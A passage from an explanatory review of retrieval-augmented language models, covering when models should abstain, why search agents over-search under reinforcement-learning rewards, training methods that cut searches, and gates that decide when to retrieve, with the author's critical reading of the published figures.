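indicates whether they help or confuse it. The system uses these two numbers to decide whether to rely on memory or on the passages, and applies the refusal threshold only if the question appears to be unknown either way. Over-refusal fell from 77.0 to 28.2 per cent, and overall accuracy rose to 52.3 per cent. For the model trained to answer from memory or decline, over-refusal fell from 46.2 to 17.6 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 67.3 to 72.9 per cent.

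These results come from prompts in which every passage was unhelpful, so relying on the model's memory was always the right choice. A fairer test would compare the method with a system that discards all passages and applies a threshold to the model's unaided answers. The method also needs extra computation, because if it estimates uncertainty from 16 sampled answers, it has to generate 32 answers for each question.

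Joren and colleagues decide when a model should abstain by combining its confidence with a judgment of whether the context is sufficient. For open models, they estimate confidence by sampling 20 answers and asking the model repeatedly whether they are correct. For commercial models, they ask for the two most likely answers and their probabilities. A separate 24-billion-parameter model labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. A logistic regression then predicts the risk of error from the confidence and the label, and the system abstains if the risk is too high.

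Moving the threshold trades coverage (the share of questions the system answers) against selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right). A medical service might accept low coverage in return for high accuracy. Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be cruder because it would lose correct answers. The leading models answered 35 to 62 per cent of such questions correctly. Some of these answers came from memory, others from lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions or from passages that supplied one missing fact.

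Adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy on HotpotQA by more than 10 per cent for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70 per cent of the questions. On MuSiQue, the label did not improve selective accuracy for Gemma, which answered only 18.4 per cent of the questions correctly. The labelling model may have missed some sufficient contexts, because it labelled each 1,600-token chunk of a long context separately and could overlook an answer that depended on facts in two chunks.

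Neither signal offers much protection against a convincing false passage, which can count as sufficient context and make the model confident as well.

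## When a model with a search tool searches too much

In the systems described so far, retrieval usually happens once, before the model answers. A search agent is a model that controls retrieval itself. It writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. The most elaborate agents, which companies sell as "deep research" systems, may search dozens of times for one question.

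A search agent can skip retrieval when it already knows the answer, but it can also over-search, calling the search tool when further results cannot improve the response. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unnecessary searches, on questions the model could answer from memory, from redundant ones, which continue after the agent has found enough evidence. Searching is also futile when a question cannot be answered, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075.

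### Why training encourages searching

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For Search-R1, an open agent that many researchers study, the score depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025). A right answer after six needless searches therefore scores the same as a right answer after none, and an extra search lowers the score only if it makes the answer wrong. If searching corrects even a few wrong answers, attempts with searches score higher on average, and the model learns to search by default.

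Tang and colleagues trained an agent with this kind of reward. By step 50 of training, it searched in nearly every attempt. The share of redundant searches kept rising, to about half.

Some developers reward extra searches on purpose. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives an attempt that earns credit for its answer a bonus for its number of tool calls, up to 30, because a keyword search may need several differently worded queries to find the right page. This bonus suits hard questions, but it could teach the model to search needlessly on easy ones.

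### What another search costs

A search has a direct fee, and its results also stay in the prompt, so the model processes them again on every later turn, as Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARE-PO*. Suppose that each search adds 500 tokens and the agent searches n times, one search per turn. The total number of result tokens it processes is

500 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 250 × n × (n + 1)

Suppose each search adds 500 tokens and, after each search, the model processes all the results so far. It then processes 7,500 tokens of results over five searches and 27,500 over ten, so doubling the searches nearly quadruples the total. Providers may charge less for text they have recently processed, but that text still takes up space in the context.

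Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, tested six open-weight agents on 830 difficult research questions. Each agent's median number of searches per question was between 14 and 33, and its median context grew to between 52,000 and 86,000 tokens. Search results made up 66 to 85 per cent of that text. One agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, ended 38 per cent of its attempts without an answer, mostly because its context was full. In many of those attempts, it had already retrieved a document containing the answer.

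A user's wait depends more on the number of turns than on the number of searches, because an agent can send several queries in one turn. GLM 5.1, the most accurate of the six models, sent almost two queries per turn and took about 11 turns per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, sent one query at a time and took about 32 turns.

### Questions that have no answer

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how a search tool affects questions that a model should decline. Their benchmark, OverSearchQA, has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones are of three kinds:

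- answer unknown (146 questions), such as who won the 2030 football World Cup
- false premise (192), such as how many eggs tigers lay
- underspecified context (256), such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state.

They matched these with answerable questions of similar meaning and length, such as "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" The model is counted as correct on an unanswerable question if it abstains, which includes asking for clarification or pointing out a false premise.

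To compare costs, Xie and colleagues introduce Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

TPC = total cost / number of correct responses

cost = generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × searches

Suppose a model answers ten questions without search, generating 100 tokens and reading 200 for each. The weighted total per question is 100 + 50 = 150. If it gets six right, TPC is 1,500/6 = 250. With one search per question, the model generates 200 tokens, reads 1,200 and gets eight right. The weighted total per question rises to 200 + 300 + 500 = 1,000, and TPC is 10,000/8 = 1,250.

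Every search in this example may have been worth making, even though Xie and colleagues treat a rising TPC as a sign of over-searching. The two extra correct responses added 8,500 to the total, or 4,250 each, and whether that is too much depends on how much a right answer is worth.

The weight of 500 per search is also doubtful. Xie and colleagues base it on a price of $5 per thousand searches and GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs about as much as 8,300 output tokens. A weight of 500 would suit a model priced at $10 per million output tokens, so TPC understates the cost of searching with a cheap model.

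Nine models answered all the questions with and without a search tool. The tool let them search Wikipedia up to ten times per question and returned three passages per search.

| Without → with search | Correct on answerable questions (%) | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5 → 71.7 | 53.5 → 47.6 | 176 → 828 |
| o4-mini | 62.5 → 73.2 | 52.3 → 49.2 | 722 → 1,020 |
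| Kimi-K2 | 62.2 → 72.5 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 221 → 657 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 60.7 → 72.1 | 52.8 → 52.5 | 281 → 812 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 62.2 → 72.8 | 53.3 → 51.2 | 1,118 → 1,292 |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0 → 54.2 | 60.8 → 27.5 | 133 → 462 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3 → 64.2 | 53.5 → 49.1 | 241 → 735 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 → 71.3 | 52.0 → 48.5 | 291 → 751 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 56.1 → 67.5 | 54.1 → 53.2 | 253 → 330 |

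Xie and colleagues report that search improved answer accuracy by 24.0 per cent and reduced abstention accuracy by 12.8 per cent, both in relative terms. Their published averages rise from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent for answers and fall from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent for abstention. The 54.7 is an error. The nine abstention figures without search average 53.6, so the fall is 5.9 percentage points, not 7.0.

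Hermes3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, accounts for over 60 per cent of that fall. Among the other eight models, abstention accuracy fell by only about 2.5 points, from 52.7 to 50.2 per cent, and Kimi-K2's rose slightly. Among these eight, it fell by about four points on questions with false premises and on underspecified questions, but not on questions whose answer is unknown. GPT-4o-mini, which marked the responses, agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 sampled responses, so a change of a point or two in a single model means little.

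The claim that search harms abstention is therefore much weaker than the headline suggests. With search, the same eight models gained 12.6 points on answerable questions. At these rates, search would increase the total number of correct responses unless more than about five in six questions were unanswerable. Even without search, the models failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions, which is a bigger problem.

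Search caused some striking failures. When asked for the coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 replied without search that nobody had confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania. A limit on repeated searches would not have prevented this, because the first search caused the error.

Xie and colleagues also estimated how many searches were unnecessary. For the questions that six of the models handled correctly, they cut each series of searches short to find the fewest that still produced a correct response. The models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70 per cent more than necessary, but only about one extra search for every four questions. The method also counts the remaining searches as unnecessary when a model gets the answer right by luck after fewer searches.

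### Effort, sources and conversations

Xie and colleagues let o4-mini use its own search tool, raised the limit from 0 to 19 searches, and averaged its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. The average was 57.4 per cent with no searches, 59.9 with one allowed and 60.9 with up to three. Higher limits did not improve it further, but tokens per correctness (TPC) roughly doubled, from 4,661 with up to three searches to 9,120 with up to 19. Abstention accuracy fell from 52.3 per cent with no searches to 46.3 with up to 19.

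Setting o4-mini to reason for longer had little effect on accuracy. From low to high effort, answer accuracy rose from 74.1 to 74.6 per cent and abstention accuracy fell from 46.6 to 45.4 per cent. These changes may be noise, since abstention accuracy at the default setting was 49.2 per cent in the main results. TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, though the increase may come from longer reasoning as well as from more searches.

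OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research, which is designed to write long research reports, answered more short factual questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini or o4-mini but abstained correctly less often. Its TPC was about 38,900, which Xie and colleagues report as 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search. It was also about 38 times that of o4-mini with search.

Poor sources also raised TPC. The average rose from 733 to 2,607 when six models searched miscellaneous web text instead of current Wikipedia, which Xie and colleagues attribute to additional searches. Answer accuracy fell by only 1.3 points and abstention accuracy hardly changed. Live web search gave the best answer accuracy (72.3 per cent) but the worst abstention accuracy (46.5 per cent), perhaps because models can find a plausible answer to almost anything on the web.

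In conversations of up to nine turns, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a final unanswerable question if the earlier questions had been answerable. If they had been unanswerable, it abstained about as often or slightly more often. Xie and colleagues describe a "snowball" of searching, because TPC rose with the length of every kind of conversation. But TPC counts input tokens, which increase as a conversation gets longer even if the model searches no more often.

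### Evidence that a question has no answer

Documents mostly record what people know, so a search seldom returns a page explaining that a question cannot be answered. Xie and colleagues used a language model to look for such "negative" evidence in the search results for unanswerable questions, and found it in only 13 to 22 per cent of the retrieved documents. Models correctly abstained 89 to 99 per cent of the time when all the results for a question were negative, but only 16 to 20 per cent when none were.

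This gap probably exaggerates the effect of the documents. A search about a future World Cup may well return a page showing that it has not happened yet, but that question is easy to decline even without such a page. A search for the capital of Georgia will return pages about Tbilisi or Atlanta, and few will explain that the question is ambiguous. Xie and colleagues tested the effect more directly by adding ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection. Average abstention accuracy rose by only 3.6 points, but the search tool may not have retrieved many of these documents.

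Changing the prompt worked better.

| Average over six models | Answer accuracy (%) | Abstention accuracy (%) | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 71.4 | 50.2 | 733 |
| Told that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9 | 60.2 | 555 |
| Given examples of when to abstain | 69.6 | 63.4 | 584 |
| Asked first whether the question is answerable | 69.9 | 61.5 | 664 |
| Negative documents added | 70.9 | 53.8 | 736 |

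The three prompts improved abstention by 10 to 13 points, several times the typical harm from search. Many models had apparently answered unanswerable questions because nothing in the prompt indicated that they could decline. The examples came close to revealing the test, since there was one for each kind of unanswerable question: a future president, the capital of the moon, and the weather with no place or time given. The prompts also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 to 1.8 points. They would therefore reduce the total number of correct responses if fewer than about one question in eight were unanswerable, which may be true of ordinary use.

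### Knowing when to stop

On long research tasks, most searches turn up no relevant document that the agent has not already seen. Liu, Mao and colleagues used human labels of which documents were relevant to each question, and found that this was true of 77.5 to 93.6 per cent of searches, depending on the agent. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, also searched least. It answered 74.1 per cent of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0 per cent with 33.

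Fewer searches would not necessarily have made the weaker agents more accurate. Failed attempts ran two to three times as long as successful ones, and in about half or more of them the agent never found a document with the answer. An agent that hasn't found the answer has good reason to keep looking, and a search that finds nothing may still rule out a wrong idea. These questions also required retrieval. When one agent found a document containing the answer and another did not, the second was right only 2.2 per cent of the time. Better queries would probably help more than a stricter limit on searches.

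Needless searches are easier to identify on simpler questions. In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Luo (2026) checked what answer Search-R1's model would have given before each of its searches on 200 HotpotQA questions. The model could already give the right answer before 143 of the 523 searches (27.3 per cent). On 60 questions, the extra searches added computation without changing the answer. On another 10, the answer went from right to wrong. These figures may be slightly too high, because checking several times per question gives a lucky guess more chances to count.

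With hindsight, Luo could have removed a quarter of the searches without losing any correct final answers. A small model trained to decide when to stop saved only 77 of 2,081 searches (3.7 per cent) on 800 other questions, and accuracy fell from 44.9 to 44.3 per cent. The savings do not account for the computing time needed to run the small model. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) stops an agent only when its evidence supports every claim the answer depends on. This reduced redundant searches and largely preserved accuracy on three benchmarks, but the method needs a list of the expected claims.

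Agents may also keep searching after judging their results useless. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents up to eight actions per question and sometimes replaced the search results with unrelated paragraphs. The agents whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions, but answered at that point on only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

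The original prompt did not mention the limit on actions or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so it was not unreasonable for the models to keep searching. But telling the smaller models about the limit mostly made them wait until their last action to stop searching. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the limit, those models made roughly twice as many calls to a failed source without getting more answers right. Forcing models to stop after five useless results worked better. It raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent across six conditions, including some in which the search tool recovered or never failed. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 40 to 51 per cent when every search failed, but that model's average gain of about two points across all six conditions was not statistically significant.

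Asking a model to use tools sparingly is not enough either. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that an instruction to use tools "only if necessary" barely changed behaviour. Prompts that did reduce tool calls also removed useful ones, and accuracy fell more for each call avoided on hard tasks than on easy ones.

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast almost never searched in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test of widely known facts, so commercial models do not search needlessly on every kind of question. On harder tasks, search usually helps, but not always. *TimeSeek* (2026) compares models' forecasts of future events with and without web search, at several points in time. Search improved every model's overall score, but it lowered the score in 6 of 50 combinations of model and time. At the earliest point, search lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.125 to 0.085 (higher is better). With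 50 comparisons, a few drops could be due to chance.

### Training agents to search less

The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each search during training. When Tang and colleagues tried this, the agent stopped making searches it needed, and training collapsed at about step 250. The penalty was the same whether or not the agent knew the answer, so it could lower its total penalty by guessing instead of searching.

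The training method SAAS first estimates what the model knows by having it attempt each question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, SAAS treats the question as known and penalizes every search on it. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that a successful attempt needed. It applies no search penalty to wrong answers, so the model gains nothing by guessing quickly. The penalties begin only after the model has learned to use search. In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model, applying them from the start lowered accuracy from 45.8 to 40.9 per cent.

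Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with other training methods on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The last column gives the share of questions answerable from memory on which the model still searched.

| Average over seven question sets | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Searched on known questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.1 | 0 | – |
| Fine-tuning on selected attempts | 45.7 | 1.56 | 52.5 |
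| Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 | 82.8 |
| StepSearch | 47.6 | 1.69 | 99.9 |
| HiPRAG | 49.8 | 2.19 | 100.0 |
| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 | 45.9 |

SAAS used 56 per cent fewer searches than HiPRAG but was 1.1 points less accurate. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it used 40 per cent fewer searches than HiPRAG and was 2.2 points more accurate. The larger SAAS model still searched on nearly half of the questions it could have answered from memory.

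HiPRAG's result is surprising because its developers designed it to reduce over-searching. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that it lowered the over-search rate from over 27 per cent in older systems to 2.3 per cent. With the same model and training algorithm, the rate fell from 5.2 to 2.3 per cent, while accuracy rose from 61.2 to 67.2 per cent. The two groups also measure over-searching differently. Wu and colleagues give the model each search query as a separate question, and count the search as unnecessary if the model's own answer matches the one it drew from the results. Tang and colleagues check whether the model could answer the original question without any search. An agent can do well on the first measure and still search on every question.

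Wu and colleagues also show that penalising only needless searches can make a model err more often when it doesn't search. HiPRAG rewards an agent for avoiding both needless searches and false statements from memory. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to avoid only needless searches, 52.7 per cent of its steps without a search contained errors, compared with 47.5 per cent under the ordinary reward. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent under the ordinary reward. Training the model to avoid both mistakes raised accuracy to 64.1 per cent.

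Before training, Ye and colleagues set a budget of tool calls for each training question. A right answer earns a higher reward if the agent stays under the budget than if it exceeds it, but always a higher reward than a wrong answer. They also trained the agent to respond to a "low" or "high" effort setting in the prompt. The table shows results on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks, where tool calls include searching, opening web pages, reading files and running code.

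| Success rate (%) / tool calls per question | Before training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5 / 8.3 | 31.9 / 5.0 | 31.9 / 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2 / 8.3 | 39.8 / 3.4 | 43.8 / 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3 / 10.7 | 57.4 / 5.2 | 54.7 / 6.1 |

For the 9-billion-parameter model at low effort, more than half of the savings came from attempts that would have reached the 20-call limit, nearly all of which had failed anyway. Stating a budget in the prompt lowered the same model's success rate from 40.2 to 35.4 per cent without reducing its calls. Another training method, OTC-PO, scores each attempt against the shortest successful one. It worked at first on the 27-billion-parameter model, but later in training the model almost stopped using tools.

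The savings did not always carry over to other tests. On four sets of questions that mostly require two facts, the 9-billion-parameter model became less accurate at both settings. On one set, its success rate fell from 75.8 to 63.2 per cent at low effort. The model made few unnecessary calls on these questions, so the training removed some that it needed.

None of these rewards encourages an agent to abstain. *BAPO* (2026) describes a reward for saying "I don't know" when all of the agent's attempts at a question fail. An agent can fail because it searched badly, even when the question has an answer, so this reward could teach it to give up too soon. The method therefore switches the reward off at times during training, partly based on how often the agent already abstains.

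## Deciding when to retrieve and limiting the harm

A search agent decides for itself when to search. In a simpler system, a separate step, called a gate here, can make that decision before the model sees any passages. The gate predicts whether the model already knows the answer and skips retrieval if it seems to. It can err by retrieving passages when the model already knows the answer, which may make a right answer wrong, or by skipping retrieval when the model doesn't know, which leaves a wrong answer uncorrected.

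### What a gate is worth

Let s be the share of known questions on which the gate skips retrieval, and m the share of unknown questions on which it skips by mistake. With p for the known share, as before,

net change = (1 − p) × (1 − m) × gain − p × (1 − s) × loss

In Pandey's test, Qwen2.5-7B knew 18.5 per cent of the questions, and retrieving every time cost it about 3 points of accuracy. Suppose a gate skips retrieval on 70 per cent of the known questions and 20 per cent of the unknown ones. Then

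net change = 0.815 × 0.80 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 0.30 × 51.2 ≈ 5.2 − 2.8 = +2.4

So a fairly crude gate turns a loss into a gain. A perfect gate would have added 6.5 points, and one that skipped retrieval on a random half of the questions would have lost 1.5.

The 18.5 per cent was measured on a slightly different set of questions from the other two rates. On the 756 questions used for those two rates, the gate would keep about 38 of the 47 corrections and let through about 26 of the 85 spoiled answers, a net gain of 1.6 points.

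Both results assume that the gate's choices are unrelated to the passages' effects on the answers, which probably overstates the gate's benefit. In the *ClashEval* tests, models switched to a passage's answer less often when they were confident. Among questions the model can already answer, a gate based on confidence would therefore tend to skip retrieval where it was least likely to do harm.

When retrieval works well, a gate can lower accuracy. It beats retrieving every time only if the harm it prevents exceeds the corrections it gives up:

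p × s × loss > (1 − p) × m × gain

In the test on climate reports, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7 to 89.3 per cent. The same hypothetical gate would have lowered the higher figure by 3 to 8 points, depending on how many correct answers the search had made wrong. It would still have saved the cost of many searches.

### Popularity as a signal

One early method decided whether to retrieve based on how well known the question's subject was. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues retrieved a paragraph only if the subject's Wikipedia page had fewer monthly views than a threshold. For each relation, such as "director" or "place of birth", they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on development questions.

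With this gate, davinci-003 answered up to 46.5 per cent of the PopQA questions correctly, 5.3 points more than with the best method that treated all questions alike. The best version of the gated system combined retrieval with passages that the model wrote from memory. A perfect gate between plain memory and the retrieved paragraph would have scored 51 per cent, because davinci-003 answered that share of the questions correctly with at least one of the two.

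The gate also halved the cost of using GPT-3, because it retrieved for only 40 per cent of questions when paired with BM25. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they answered so few questions correctly without retrieval that the best thresholds triggered it almost every time.

A subject's popularity only loosely predicts whether a model knows about it. The correlation between the logarithm of the subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly was roughly 0.4 for davinci-003 and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. Questions about which country something is in showed no visible trend, probably because names often reveal the answer.

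The WiTQA dataset allows a finer rule because it records how often Wikipedia mentions each subject and how often it mentions the subject and relation together. A system that uses both counts can retrieve passages for an obscure fact about a famous person and rely on the model's memory for a well-known fact about a little-known person.

Applying either rule requires identifying the question's subject and relation. This is easy for PopQA, because its questions come from templates, but many real questions have no single subject with a Wikipedia page. A popularity threshold also doesn't account for recent events, which may have changed the facts about a famous subject.

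### Asking the model what it knows

A more direct approach is to test the model itself. Wang and colleagues ran InstructGPT and ChatGPT on a set of training questions with and without passages. They labelled a question as known if the answer without passages was at least as good, and as unknown if the passages improved it. They discarded questions that the model got wrong both ways. They then tried four ways of predicting the label of a new question:

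- asking the model whether it needed additional information
- asking the same thing after showing it some labelled examples
- training a small classifier, BERT, on the labelled questions
- finding the 3 to 10 most similar training questions by their embeddings, and treating the new question as known if the known share among them was at least as high as in the whole training set.

| Average score over five question sets | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
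|---|---|---|
| Never retrieving | 65.5 | 67.9 |
| Always retrieving | 66.4 | 67.8 |
| Asking the model | 65.8 | 67.9 |
| Asking with examples | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Trained classifier | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| Similar questions | 68.2 | 70.6 |

Asking the model whether it needed retrieval worked no better than always retrieving. When it answered that it didn't, that was correct only about 70 to 73 per cent of the time. Deciding by looking up similar questions worked best, but it beat always retrieving by only 1.8 points for InstructGPT and 2.9 for ChatGPT. On StrategyQA, retrieval lowered InstructGPT's accuracy from 71.2 to 69.4 per cent, and this method raised it to 71.6, just 0.4 points above the accuracy without retrieval.

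These labels record whether passages help, which is what a gate has to predict. But they describe one model with one retriever, so they go out of date if someone improves the search engine or replaces the model.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *When Do LLMs Need Retrieval Augmentation?*, asked models to answer each question and say whether they were certain, then retrieved passages only for the uncertain answers. Their published figures give both error rates for this way of deciding when to retrieve on Natural Questions.

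| Share of questions on which the gate would skip retrieval (%) | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95 | 78 |
| ChatGPT | 86 | 62 |
| GPT-4 | 91 | 72 |
| Llama 2 7B, threatened with punishment | 55 | 23 |

With the ordinary prompt, all three models expressed certainty about most of the questions they got wrong. A gate with GPT-4's error rates would have raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by only about 1 point in the earlier example, because the gate would have triggered retrieval for only about a quarter of the questions.

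The last row comes from a prompt that threatened punishment for a wrong answer given as certain. It made Llama 2 much more cautious but lowered its accuracy from 29.9 to 22.8 per cent. Another prompt challenged each answer after Llama 2 had given it. Its replies then expressed uncertainty about 97 per cent of the questions, including nearly all of those it had answered correctly. A gate built on these replies would retrieve almost every time.

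Ni and colleagues also tested the gate with passages of different quality, on 500 questions that had a gold passage. The top BM25 passage contained the answer for 26 per cent of the questions, and the top passage from an embedding retriever contained it for 61 per cent.

| Accuracy (%) | No passages | BM25 | Embedding retriever | Gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, always retrieving | 46.8 | 22.8 | 50.6 | 80.0 |
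| ChatGPT, retrieving when uncertain | 46.8 | 44.8 | 49.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4, always retrieving | 59.2 | 57.2 | 69.8 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4, retrieving when uncertain | 59.2 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 67.6 |

With poor passages, the gate kept ChatGPT from losing half its accuracy. With gold passages, it lowered both models' accuracy by 19 or 20 points, because their confidence was high on so many wrong answers. With the embedding retriever, which is closest to ordinary use, the gate did slightly worse than always retrieving for ChatGPT and clearly worse for GPT-4.

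Ni and colleagues report better results when they also prompted ChatGPT to explain its answer. It then scored 55.0 per cent with the gate and the embedding retriever, against 50.6 when always retrieving. Most of that improvement had little to do with the gate, since asking for an explanation raised ChatGPT's accuracy to 53.0 per cent without retrieval, and the prompt for the always-retrieving system apparently did not include the same instruction.

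### Other signals

FLARE, a method from 2023, checks for doubt while the model is writing, whereas a model's stated certainty comes after it has written an answer. The model drafts its next sentence, and if the probability of any token in the draft falls below a threshold, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review, notes that FLARE builds its search query from the draft. If the model drafted "The bridge opened in 1931" and gave "1931" a probability of 0.2, below the threshold, the system would search for when the bridge opened before a wrong year could affect the rest of the answer.

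A word can have a low probability because the sentence could continue in several good ways, rather than because the model lacks a fact. For example, "opened", "was completed" and "dates from" could each have a low probability even if the model gives the year a high one. DRAGIN (2024) therefore ignores very common words when looking for uncertain tokens. It also uses the model's attention to choose the words of the query. Neither method can catch an error that the model writes with high probability.

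Adaptive-RAG, also from 2024, bases the decision to retrieve on the question instead of the answer. A small trained model sorts questions into three groups by how complex they look. The system answers the simplest group without retrieval, retrieves once for the middle group, and retrieves repeatedly for the most complex. For repeated retrieval it uses IRCoT, which searches again with each new sentence of the model's reasoning. Complexity is a sensible way to estimate how many searches a question needs, but it is a poor guide to whether the question needs any. A simple question about an obscure village may need a search, while a model may be able to answer a complicated question about a famous war without one.

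Self-RAG (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to decide when to retrieve. The model learns to write special markers in its text that indicate whether it should retrieve, whether a passage is relevant, and whether the passage supports what the model has written. A stronger model produced the training labels by judging which texts would benefit from a search, so the labels teach the model which kinds of question usually need one, but not which facts it can already recall.

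### Elaborate methods against simple ones

The original tests of these methods used different models, retrievers and questions. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods under the same conditions: Llama 3.1 8B as the model, BM25 as the retriever, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Questions in three of the datasets (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA) mostly need one fact, and questions in the other three (2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue) need several. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

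Eight of the methods came from recent papers on adaptive retrieval. The other 27 were general measures of uncertainty that researchers had developed for other purposes. One of the simplest is the average entropy of the tokens in an answer. For each token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

summed over every token *y* that the model could have written. If the model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, H is about 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, H is about 0.69. Another measure samples several answers to the same question and calculates how similar their wording is. For each measure, a small classifier learned from training questions which scores should trigger retrieval.

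The table shows the published results averaged over the datasets in each group. SeaKR checks the model's internal state for uncertainty, and Rowen compares answers across languages and models.

| | One-fact questions (% right) | Several-fact questions (% right) | Retriever calls per question | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieving | 41.9 | 23.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Always retrieving once | 47.3 | 29.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
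| IRCoT | 45.1 | 34.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| FLARE | 44.5 | 29.5 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1 | 34.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0 | 33.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| SeaKR | 44.3 | 31.3 | 1.6 | 13.1 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 44.9 | 30.0 | 7.7 | 60.8 |
| Average token entropy | 48.7 | 29.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Similarity of sampled answers | 49.2 | 29.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

On questions that need only one fact, the two simple measures beat every elaborate method and made fewer calls to the model. Rowen, one of the elaborate methods, called the model about 61 times per question and was still less accurate than a system that retrieved once for every question.

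On questions that need several facts, DRAGIN, IRCoT and Adaptive-RAG were on average 4 to 5 points more accurate than uncertainty measures, so the averages don't support Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that uncertainty measures match the elaborate methods on these questions too. The uncertainty measures triggered retrieval for at least 90 per cent of the questions, so using them was nearly the same as always retrieving once. The three methods did better because they searched more than once, while the uncertainty measures only decided whether to run a single search.

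The gates' advantage on one-fact questions is also small. It comes mostly from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, because on SQuAD the gates again retrieved nearly every time. TriviaQA was the only one of the three on which retrieval lowered accuracy overall, from 63.6 to 61.0 per cent. The gate based on similar answers retrieved for 22 per cent of those questions and scored 64.6 per cent, which is five more right answers out of 500 than the model gave without retrieval. The margin of error on each score is about two points either way.

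Two choices in the comparison favour the simple measures. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried several classifiers for each measure and reported the best one, judged by the final results. When they averaged over the classifiers instead, the leading measure was the probability the model gave to its own answer, which is among the simplest such measures. The count of model calls also seems to treat a batch of sampled answers as a single call, since it equals one plus the number of retrievals for every uncertainty measure. This is fair for token entropy, which needs only one answer, but it understates the computation needed for measures that compare several.

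### Accuracy without good decisions

The same study measured how well each method could tell questions the model knew the answer to from those it didn't. DRAGIN, the most accurate method overall, was close to the worst at this. Its AUC averaged 0.52 over the six datasets, where guessing gives 0.5, and its error figures show that it treated practically every question as unknown. So its good results came from when and how it searched while writing, rather than from identifying which questions needed retrieval.

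Average token entropy had a mean AUC of 0.68, the best in the table but still modest. Adaptive-RAG did no better than chance on TriviaQA (0.49) but reached 0.71 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. This fits the idea that a question's complexity predicts whether a model lacks the answer only when questions are hard because of their structure. SeaKR showed the opposite pattern, with 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.37 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

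Gates also have to work on questions unlike those used to set them up. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained the classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, final accuracy usually fell by less than 4 per cent. The classifiers' recognition of questions the model could answer without retrieval declined more, and they retrieved more often. A gate that retrieves too often behaves like a system that always retrieves, so final accuracy can stay about the same even when the gate makes worse decisions.

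These results cover only one 8-billion-parameter model and a word-matching retriever. A better retriever would increase the gain from retrieval and probably reduce the loss, so a gate would help less. A larger model would answer more questions correctly without retrieval, so there would be more correct answers for a gate to protect.

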